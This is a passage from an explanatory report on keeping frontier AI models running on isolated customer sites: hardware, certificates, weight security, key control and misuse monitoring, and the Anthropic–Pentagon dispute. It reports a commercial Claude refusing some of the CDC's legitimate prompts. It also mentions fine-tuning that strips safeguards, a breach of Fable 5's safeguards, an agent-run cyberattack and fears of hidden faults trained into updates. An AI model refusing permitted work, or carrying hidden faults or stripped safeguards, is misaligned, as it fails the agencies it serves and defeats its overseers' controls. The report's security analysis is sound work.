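| Illustrative model, 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1.0 TB | 1 | 0.536 TB |
| Illustrative model, 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2.0 TB | 2 | 1.072 TB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 8 | 2.8 TB | 2 | 0.272 TB |

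By this count, Kimi K3 would fit on 16 accelerators, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 for serving it. Most of the extra accelerators are needed once people start using the model.

While a model is answering, the software stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Each conversation needs its own memory for these results, and the amount grows with the length of the text. The memory needed per token varies a lot between models. If a model needed 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 20,000 tokens would take 2 gigabytes, and the spare half-terabyte in the one-server example would hold about 270 such conversations at once.

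Long inputs use up the space much faster. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, enough for several thick books. At the same assumed 100 kilobytes per token, such an input would need 100 gigabytes. Two servers running Kimi K3 at 8 bits could hold only two of these inputs at a time, while 64 accelerators of the same size could hold more than 90.

Speed is the other reason for the larger number of chips. The chips have to read a large part of the weights from memory to produce each token, and they finish sooner when more of them share the reading. Extra chips also help the model process a long document faster before it starts to answer. A system with the minimum hardware may work well for a dozen analysts but become unusable when a whole ministry logs in at once.

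A customer can buy just enough hardware to keep a few essential uses going after a cutoff, perhaps slowly and with short inputs, or spend more to maintain normal service. A customer who can manage with the first option during an emergency may save a great deal of money, but should decide in advance who will get access. Either way, the customer needs at least one spare server, because a model that only just fits on its hardware stops when a single accelerator fails.

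Customers usually can't work out how much hardware a closed model needs, because vendors seldom publish the number of parameters. Google does much of this work for its air-gapped platform. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the company surveys the site to check space, power, cooling and connectivity, then draws up a design and gives a planning document to a hardware supplier, which delivers the equipment already built into racks. Shirodkar (2025) says that deployments can range from a single server to hundreds of racks, and that customers can go through Google or their preferred suppliers to buy the Nvidia Blackwell systems that run Gemini.

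The customer can still check the result by asking for a performance figure that reflects its own work, such as the response time when 200 people each submit a 50-page document. It should also ask about the maximum input length. A lower limit keeps the hardware affordable, but an application designed for the longer inputs of a public cloud may need changes to work. For the connected version of its platform, for example, Google Cloud has listed a form of Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled "128k", a limit of roughly 128,000 tokens.

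### Carrying in the files and checking them

Google's instructions tell staff to download the platform software from Google Cloud on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive, carry the drive to the isolated site and upload the files to a machine there. They also bring a copy of the documentation, since nobody inside can look up an error message online. Google's overview doesn't explain whether Gemini's weights come in the same package or by a separate route, such as preloaded on the racks. A buyer should find out, because that determines whether its own staff could reload the model.

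Getting approval to bring in the model files usually takes longer than copying them. A drive that reads 100 megabytes a second can transfer one terabyte in just under three hours, and a fast solid-state drive can do it in minutes. Before approving the transfer, a security team may want to scan the drive on a separate machine, record who carried it and make sure it won't leave the building again.

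Next, staff use a checksum to verify that the files are intact. A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's entire contents, and it will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. Google names two methods, MD5 and SHA256. Both catch copying errors, but SHA256 protects better against deliberate tampering because an attacker can build two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

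A checksum is only as trustworthy as the reference value that staff compare it with. Someone who can replace the files on a drive can also replace a checksum stored on it. Staff should therefore get the reference value separately, for instance on paper or by telephoning a named person at the vendor.

Digital signatures offer stronger protection because the customer can check them against a certificate already on the machine. Google uses them on its air-gapped appliance, a rugged, portable version of the platform. Google Cloud's *Rotate package validation certificate* explains that the appliance holds a root certificate and uses it to validate the certificates of the keys that sign each release. The appliance can then confirm offline that a package came from Google.

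These checks establish that the file is the one the vendor sent, but not that it is the model the customer ordered or that it works as well as the version in the public cloud. To test this, the customer can prepare a few hundred questions from its own work, ask the cloud version before delivery, and repeat them on the installed copy. The answers won't match word for word, but a large drop in quality would be visible. The customer can use the same questions again after every update.

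Once everything works, it makes sense to put the original drives and their checksums in a safe. If a storage system fails after a cutoff, those drives may be the only way to restore the model. If the weights are encrypted, the backup is useless without the key.

### Starting the model and connecting people to it

Running a model requires serving software, which loads the weights into the accelerators, collects requests from many users and returns the answers. Google's platform runs on its own approved version of the Linux operating system and supports Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts software across a group of machines and restarts it elsewhere when one fails. A customer with an open-weight model can choose the serving software and find engineers who know it, while a customer with a closed model generally has to use what the vendor supplies. The closed-model customer could therefore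 lose the serving software as well as the weights.

Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* gives step-by-step instructions for starting Gemini on the connected version of the platform. They give a good idea of the work involved, although the air-gapped version will differ. An administrator first creates an endpoint, the network address where applications send requests, and then deploys the model to it. The administrator also sets up the local network so that computers can find the address, creates an account for the application and generates a key for it. The application exchanges the key for an access token valid for 12 hours.

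Administrators have to request that token from a computer on the same local network as the Gemini machine. The guide doesn't establish whether the local system would keep issuing tokens if the link to Google stayed down, so this is worth testing. If it stopped issuing them, users of the connected version could lose access within half a day, even with the weights on site. An air-gapped installation avoids this problem only if everything needed for logging in is also on site.

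Customers using the air-gapped version can connect their own login system and decide what each group of users may do, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. The platform logs activity, and customers can feed those logs into their own security monitoring.

Unlike the public version, the model can't search the web, so it can't answer questions about events after its training unless someone supplies the documents. Most organisations will also want to connect it to their own files, which usually requires an embedding model. This smaller model turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. Google offers two for air-gapped sites, one for English and one for more than 100 languages, and each accepts passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The embedding model also needs to keep working after a cutoff,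 because a customer that switches to a different one has to process its entire archive again.

### Who operates the site

Someone on site has to manage an air-gapped system. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* offers three options: Google runs the site, a trusted partner runs it, or the two share the work. Customers can set conditions on the operators' citizenship and security clearances.

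Google's technical guides divide the work between an infrastructure operator, who looks after the underlying system, and platform administrators, who manage the services the customer's departments use. For example, according to Google Cloud's *Manually reissue PKI web certificates*, platform administrators can renew certificates in the areas they manage, but only a member of the infrastructure operator's group can renew the system's own.

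That division is important in a cutoff. Even if a ministry's own employees are the platform administrators, the people with access to the system's lowest layers work for Google, so the ministry may have less control than it thinks. If Google withdraws those people, the model can keep running at first, but the remaining staff may lack the permissions or training to repair it. A local partner with local staff is safer, though the partner may also rely on Google for advice and parts.

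The customer can reduce the risk by having a few of its own people trained and authorised as infrastructure operators from the start, even if a contractor does the daily work. It should also keep emergency administrator credentials in a sealed envelope and check once or twice a year that they still work. The customer's operators could practise some of the work on Google's simulated version of the air-gapped platform, which is offered for building and testing applications without the physical hardware.

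### Updates and help

Google promises customers a fully managed Gemini endpoint with "zero-touch" updates, which is plausible where Google has a connection to the machine. Behind an air gap, a person has to bring in each new release and repeat the checks on it. Google says that customers can install upgrades one part at a time without interrupting the service. That helps, but a cautious customer will still test each release on a spare server first.

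Platform updates fix security flaws and keep the parts of the system compatible. For example, the platform's scanner for vulnerable software needs a new list of known flaws from time to time, or it will miss any discovered since the last delivery. A new model version may give better answers but can also change how existing applications behave. The right to install platform updates while keeping the old model is therefore worth insisting on.

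Google's documentation isn't a reliable guide to which model version a customer will receive. In June 2026, Google Cloud's list of models for air-gapped sites, *Available Generative AI models*, contained only the two embedding models, although Gemini had been on general sale for such sites since August 2025. A buyer who wants a particular version, or new versions at regular intervals, needs to put that in the contract.

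Support is also slower. Google tells customers using the connected version to contact their Google representative if their Gemini endpoint goes down. It warns air-gapped customers that the software interface normally used to open support requests may not be available, and refers them to their account manager. Since the vendor's engineers can't log in, local staff have to describe the fault, or export log files after someone has checked that they contain nothing secret. If that isn't enough, an engineer has to travel to the site, and may need a security clearance that takes months to obtain.

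None of this is unusual for classified systems, but it affects how many people the customer must employ. An organisation used to cloud services may have nobody who can diagnose a faulty accelerator or a failed Kubernetes upgrade. Until it has such staff, its access to the model depends on the vendor's willingness to provide support.

### What expires

An air-gapped system can stop working properly even if nobody turns it off, because its programs prove their identity to each other with digital certificates, which all expire. Updates normally replace many of these certificates in time, so a customer may not notice them until the updates stop.

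Google has documented this problem for a related product, the software-only version of its platform, which runs on a customer's own servers. Google Cloud's *Renew expired cluster certificates manually* explains that the main certificates last one year by default and don't renew themselves, though Google replaces them whenever the customer upgrades. If they expire, the central control software can no longer communicate with its own components, and administrators can't manage the programs on the system. They can't start new programs or move existing ones off a broken machine, although programs that are already running may continue for a while.

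An administrator can fix this without contacting Google. One command on each control machine renews the certificates, using a certificate authority (the local issuer) already stored there. In Google's example, the authority remains valid for about ten years. After the renewal, the administrator must restart several components, because some read their certificate only when they start. If the administrator forgets one, it keeps using the old certificate and fails when that expires, perhaps weeks later.

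The air-gapped racks have their own procedure for reissuing the certificates on their web addresses. Staff can do this on site, and a customer can have its own certificate authority sign them. Google's guide to the procedure gives no standard lifetime for the certificates. The one-year figure applies to the software-only product, so a buyer of the racks should get the certificate lifetimes in writing, along with a full list of everything that expires. That list may be long, since Google Cloud's *Configure secret rotations* for the portable appliance includes access keys, administrator passwords and certificates for components as minor as the chassis.

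The root certificate that the appliance uses to check new releases also needs replacing periodically, and the replacement comes with a Google release. A customer cut off from Google would have no new releases to check, so the lack of a new root might not matter. It could matter if staff had to reinstall from old drives and the appliance rejected the packages because their certificates had expired. Google's instructions don't cover that case.

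Customers must supply their own licences for the databases and security tools in the marketplace for Google's air-gapped racks, which come from companies such as MongoDB and Elastic, and each licence has its own terms. The certificate guides don't make clear whether Gemini itself checks a licence expiry date and won't start after it, so the customer should ask the vendor for a contractual promise on this point.

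If the vendor stops all deliveries and help, the effects would arrive at different times:

| What the site depends on | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor staff who operate the system | Daily administration, unless local staff take over | The day they leave |
| Vendor engineers | Repair of faults that local staff can't solve | At the first such fault |
| A decryption key that the vendor issues | The model | Possibly at the next restart |
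| A licence check in the model's software, if there is one | The model | On the licence's end date |
| Licences for other companies' software | The databases or tools concerned | On each licence's end date |
| Platform certificates | Management of the system, until staff renew them | Within a year by default on Google's software-only product; ask for the figure on other products |
| Security fixes | Protection against newly discovered flaws | Immediately, with the risk growing over time |
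| New model versions | Improvements; the installed version keeps working | Immediately |
| Spare parts | Capacity, and eventually the whole service | When failures have used up the spares |

The last row gives the outer limit for a well-run site. Grider's supercomputers at Los Alamos used to last five to six years and now last three to five, according to Vox. This is probably partly because better machines become available, so a customer with no alternative could keep old ones running longer. It would need to buy spare accelerators, power supplies and drives with the original order, because an exporting government that blocks a model may well block the chips too.

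The customer can find end dates that are many months away by setting the clock forward on a test copy, first by 13 months and then to just after the contract ends. Staff should restart the machines each time and see what fails. Disconnecting and restarting the machine before acceptance won't reveal these dates. Running the real site for a month with the vendor's people out of the building would also help. Local staff would spend that month renewing a certificate, replacing a server and reloading the model from the drives in the safe, using only the manuals they had brought in.

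## Guarding the weights when the vendor cannot watch

A vendor can't see into a site that can run for a month without its people. Vendors are reluctant to allow such sites abroad because they worry that someone could steal the weights or misuse the model without their noticing. Governments that control exports have similar concerns, and the US order of June 2026 followed a report that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The customer also has reason to study these concerns, because the measures that reassure the vendor also determine who can switch the model off.

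### How secure a host would have to be

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined the usual scale for protection against weight theft. Its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank systems by the strongest attacker they can probably stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
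| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A programme against insider threats, at least two dozen security staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
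| SL5 | Plausibly, even the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A stolen copy is easy to exploit. RAND points out that the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a theft could also help a rival build its next model.

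Frontier developers themselves seem to be at about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 assessment that also credits them with a few SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's practice of letting only approved programs run. *Security*, an undated talk, puts most of them slightly lower, finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Both are outside estimates, not audits. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model is very different from copying its weights, but a vendor considering a foreign host faces the same weak point, a third party with legitimate access.

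RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. If the same rule applied to customers, a host would have to meet SL3 today and probably a higher level later. According to AI Lab Watch, which doubts that Google DeepMind's security plans are credible, the company's safety framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 as models become more capable. A host that qualifies for this year's model might therefore not qualify for next year's.

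SL3 looks too low for a defence ministry, because it is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and foreign intelligence services already target such ministries. A vendor could reasonably ask for SL4, though the ministry would have reason to question why it should exceed the vendor's own standard. RAND doesn't settle the argument, since it describes its levels as a tool for calibration, not a compliance regime. The two sides would have to write their own list of measures and agree on an inspector.

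A ministry running a model on an air-gapped network would start with some advantages. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and complete isolation is one of the measures it lists for SL5, its highest security level. Ministries also have guarded buildings and staff with clearances, but they are much less likely to have two dozen security specialists available for one server room.

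Some of the stricter measures would be tolerable on such a site. At SL4, RAND suggests using cables or other hardware to limit all data leaving the protected machines to, say, 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 137 megabytes a day, roughly 23 million words of plain text. RAND also advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy might be enough for a thief. That lowers the limit to about 2.3 million words a day, or 2,300 for each of 1,000 employees. This would be enough for most office work, but perhaps not for programming agents, which can produce a lot of text.

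Even a host with excellent security adds risk, because a thief needs to steal only one copy. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, a vendor with 20 sites has an annual risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but they help explain why a vendor might make an exception for one ally and still refuse to sell the same arrangement as a product.

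RAND's levels also leave out the possibility that the host itself wants to copy the model. A foreign government may have an intelligence service and a national AI company that would like to see the weights. A vendor worried about this needs protection that works against the host, even though the host owns the building.

### Running weights the host cannot read

Confidential computing is the main technical way to protect a closed model's weights on a customer's site. The processor keeps a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, that even the machine's administrator can't read. It can also produce an attestation, which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes as signed evidence that the enclave ran the intended code.

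1. The vendor encrypts the weights before delivery. The customer can store and back up the files, but to anyone without the key they are noise.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a checksum of the software it has loaded, including the serving software.
3. The processor signs that checksum with a secret key that belongs to the chip. It includes a fresh random number from whoever is checking, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.
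4. A key server verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificates and compares the checksum with a list of approved software. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can open.
5. The encrypted weights travel to the accelerators, which decrypt them only inside protected memory. The model answers questions there, and only the answers come out.

RAND sets three conditions for this to count at SL4. The hardware must resist physical attack. The key must originate inside the protected hardware and never leave it. The enclave may run only prespecified, audited and signed code that can output nothing except the model's responses. Without the last condition, an approved program with a badly written debugging function could leak the weights even if the encryption were flawless.

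### Who controls the key

The fourth step determines how reliably the customer can keep using the model. The key server can be in the vendor's data centre or on the customer's premises, and whoever controls its list of approved machines decides whether the model starts.

| What the machine needs in order to start | What happens if the vendor stops cooperating | What the vendor risks |
|---|---|---|
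| Approval from the vendor's server each time | The model stops at the next restart, or sooner if the approval is time-limited | Little, since it can refuse at any moment |
| Approval from a sealed key device on site, which the vendor has set up | The model keeps starting until the device fails or its permission runs out | The host could tamper with the device |
| A key locked inside the machine's own chips | Restarts work, but replacement chips can't read the files | The host could attack the chips |
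| A key in the customer's own store | The customer can restart, repair and reload the model from backups | The host could decrypt the weights and copy them |

The first arrangement lets the vendor shut the model off, even with no other way into the building. This can work behind an air gap too. Staff could carry the machine's attestation out on a drive and bring back an encrypted key, though this would be tedious. The vendor could end the service by no longer sending keys.

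The last arrangement is the best for continuity but requires the most trust from the vendor. Measures against theft make continuity harder here. A customer preparing for a cutoff wants a spare key in a safe, but RAND's SL4 condition is that the key never leaves the hardware, so the only key can be lost if a board burns out. At SL5, RAND wants keys to be irrecoverable, with no other means of access.

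A sealed device on site is the most plausible compromise for a foreign ministry, while splitting the key among several holders is better suited to escrow. The customer would want at least two devices, permission that does not expire, and authority to approve replacement accelerators without asking the vendor. The machine also needs local copies of the chip maker's certificates, because an attestation is useless if nobody can verify it. The relevant chip makers are mostly American, so a customer that has agreed with the AI vendor on how to handle the key may still depend on another company under the same export laws.

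### Protection against someone holding the machine

Confidential computing became harder to trust in 2025, when researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, Wiretap and TEE.fail, that let an attacker with physical access to a machine defeat its protections on Intel and AMD processors. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, put the cost of the attack's hardware at under 50 euros. TEE.fail worked on the newest generation of processors.

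The TEE.fail attack also affected AI chips. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected environment in the ordinary processor next to the accelerator, and the TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, showed that breaking that environment also breaks the accelerator's attestation. A vendor's key server could then receive a valid signature from a machine that wasn't protecting anything.

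Intel responded in its notice on the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of what its products are meant to stop, and AMD took the same position. That is defensible for a public cloud, where the provider guards the building and customers are trying to keep out other tenants and remote hackers. But on a customer's premises it excludes the main threat, because the customer has round-the-clock physical access and is the party the vendor wants to keep away from the weights.

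Better hardware will take time. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which security staff from several AI companies helped to shape, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for accelerators that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between chips and resist tampering. They find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Google uses for Gemini on customers' sites, still depend on the neighbouring processor for part of this. Their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, and they warn that chip features take years to develop.

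For now, a vendor that sends encrypted weights abroad relies partly on cryptography and partly on the host's good behaviour. It can add sealed racks, cameras, two-person access rules and surprise inspections, which make it harder to copy the weights undetected but don't make copying impossible. That may be enough when the host values its relationship with the vendor. These measures probably won't reassure a vendor about a government it already distrusts, and no encryption product on the market is likely to change that.

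### Safeguards that stay with the model

Misuse is a separate problem because it can happen without theft. Some safeguards come with the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is built into the weights. Filters that check questions and answers are separate programs, but the vendor can install them on the same machines.

A host with readable weights could remove both. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone holding open weights can override built-in safeguards at little cost through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to their own work. The same would apply to a closed model delivered unencrypted. A contract can forbid removing the safeguards, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that licence terms stop much, citing reports that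 Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military projects despite an explicit ban.

Confidential computing can help keep the filter on. If the approved software includes the filter, a machine with it switched off will fail attestation and won't get the key. The same check can rule out unapproved fine-tuning. But the filter will still go out of date. After the June suspension, Anthropic put a stricter classifier in front of Fable 5 for everyone at once, whereas an isolated site would have had to wait for someone to carry it in and test it.

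Other safeguards don't carry over to an air-gapped system. The vendor can't suspend accounts, because the host creates them. It also can't compare traffic across customers, which matters because careful attackers spread their work out. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example of requests that look like ordinary research individually but suggest a cyberattack when read together. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

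An air gap alone removes some of this danger. A criminal with a stolen password can't log in from another country, and an agent on an isolated network can't attack a company on the internet. The users are usually employees whose names the host knows. The remaining risk comes mostly from insiders and from hosts that deliberately use the model in ways the vendor forbids, since a person can always carry the model's answers out of the building.

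### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's data-retention rules show how much at least one vendor values monitoring. Many business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the vendor discards prompts and answers after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped applying those agreements by default to its most capable models and kept the data for 30 days, including when customers bought the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Its other models stayed under the old terms.

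Banks and other regulated firms objected because they would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and let outsiders see material that only cleared staff may read. In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of those logs for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

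The security chief of Wells Fargo, an American bank, described the result as the bank keeping custody of the data while Anthropic runs the detection. By data he meant the logs. The weights stay on the servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners, so EFS does not protect the bank against a cutoff.

EFS entered public beta in November. Its alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, according to Pogorelec. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic didn't disclose the length of the rolling window or argue that 30 days in particular was necessary. A buyer negotiating a similar system for an isolated site would need both figures, at least to work out how much storage to order.

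In August, OpenAI proposed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer can likewise keep its content, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's published design, by contrast, emphasises alerts to the customer.

### Monitoring without a connection

This division of work looks technically feasible behind an air gap. The vendor would deliver its detection programs with the model, the logs would stay on site, and the host's cleared staff would review the alerts. EFS offers a partial precedent, because on Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic has therefore accepted that another company can run its detection. But those companies are large American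 partners that also host the model, and a foreign ministry would have to earn the same confidence from scratch.

The site would lose the comparison with other customers, and its detection programs would detect only the attack patterns included in the last delivery. Running them would also take some computing power, which the hardware order should include.

The harder problem is what happens after an alert. EFS suits a bank because the bank wants to catch a thief using its credentials or a misbehaving agent. A ministry whose leadership has ordered a forbidden use has no reason to report itself. A vendor could ask for an OpenAI-style signal, a monthly count of alerts by category and severity that staff check and carry across the air gap. An ordinary ministry might agree, but an intelligence agency might refuse because even a rise in alerts about one type of weapon could reveal what it was working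 on. On-site inspection by security-cleared staff from the vendor or an auditor both sides accept would reveal less to outsiders but cost more.

None of this lets the vendor stop a misuse in progress unless it also has some control over the key, so monitoring and key control tend to be negotiated together. The customer should be careful about how the contract connects them. If the right to run the model ended when reports stopped arriving, the customer would lose access whenever a courier arrangement broke down or an export order forbade the vendor to receive the reports. It would be safer to agree that local detection continues, that the host keeps the logs for later inspection, and that the parties talk after a missed report before the vendor refuses a key.

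## Classified deployments and what vendors can still do in them

Anthropic has received no monitoring reports from American classified networks. The version of its Claude model that the US Defense Department uses comes with a program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Apart from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, these networks offer the best public evidence of how a closed model works outside its maker's control. In 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out, and two federal courts had to consider what the company could still do to a model it had already delivered.

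### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

A classified cloud is a group of data centres that a government has approved for secret material, kept separate from the provider's ordinary ones. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*.

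Claude reached classified systems through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' technology into systems for a customer. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software mainly to governments and armed forces, offered Claude on a Level 6 system hosted by AWS. Anthropic therefore didn't have to build an approved system of its own, but it did need clearance to support secret work, and the department's vetting took 18 months.

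Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude trained for national security customers. Claude Gov works better with classified documents than the standard Claude, which may refuse to handle them. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) says the Pentagon has used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans.

The fullest description of how a new version arrives is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

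1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract.
2. The cloud provider and the department test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people.
3. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
4. The department approves the model for operational use.

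After that, the model doesn't change. Anthropic can't read the prompts, and it can't patch Claude as it would ordinary software, because a change means training a new model to replace the old one. Anthropic's usage policy still applies as a contract term, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

This evidence covers only Anthropic and came mostly from the company's own head of public-sector business, but the government did not rebut it. Whoever runs the servers can presumably turn them off, so in a system like this one the cloud provider and the integrator have more immediate power over the service than the model's maker does.

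### The quarrel over two uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for defence customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

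Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to direct weapons by itself, since a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that existing law doesn't account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans. The department had worked under both limits since it began using Claude Gov and, as far as Anthropic knew, had not objected.

The department's principle was that no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, cited two incidents. In December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's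 president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Anthropic offered contract language saying it had no veto. A general would still understandably dislike the idea of the phone call.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

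Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave those that depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help during the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

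Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The first law, from 2010, deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The California court suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a hearing, and had no real basis for suspecting sabotage. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

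The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might "poison" an update, meaning train hidden faults into it.

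The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told that court that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff couldn't log into a department system to change a running model. Michael had also argued that Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, for example through engineers with security clearances. The company replied that only the department could let those engineers in, and that they would work under the department's supervision.

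The appeals court had already declined to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September, they ruled 2–1 for the government.

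Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. In answer to the point about the kill switch, they wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

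The rulings can stand together because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law. In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s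 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What Anthropic could still do

The judges disagreed about whether Anthropic's control over future versions of Claude made the company a supply chain risk. Neither ruling depends on a finding that Anthropic could access a classified network and stop Claude. Customers interested in continuity need to know how each kind of pressure would affect a copy that is already running.

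| What the vendor might do | Could Anthropic do it to the Pentagon's Claude? | What would happen to the installed copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off remotely | No | Nothing |
| Alter it remotely | No | Nothing |
| Train hidden faults into the next version | Possibly, but the department tests each version first | Nothing, until the department replaces it |
| Withhold the next version | Yes, subject to its contracts and any government order | It keeps running but falls behind newer models |
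| Refuse to change how the model behaves | Yes, with the same qualification | It keeps its existing faults and refusals |
| Withdraw its engineers | Yes, with the same qualification | It keeps running, but problems take longer to solve |

Withholding the next version is the easiest of these to carry out, because the vendor only has to stop delivering. The appeals court's majority had a point here, because a military that plans around a steady supply of better models depends on the company that trains them, even if it guards the current one well.

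An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, shows why a vendor's refusal to change a model can matter. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If Anthropic had been unwilling or forbidden to help, the CDC would have had a working model that refused part of the agency's work.

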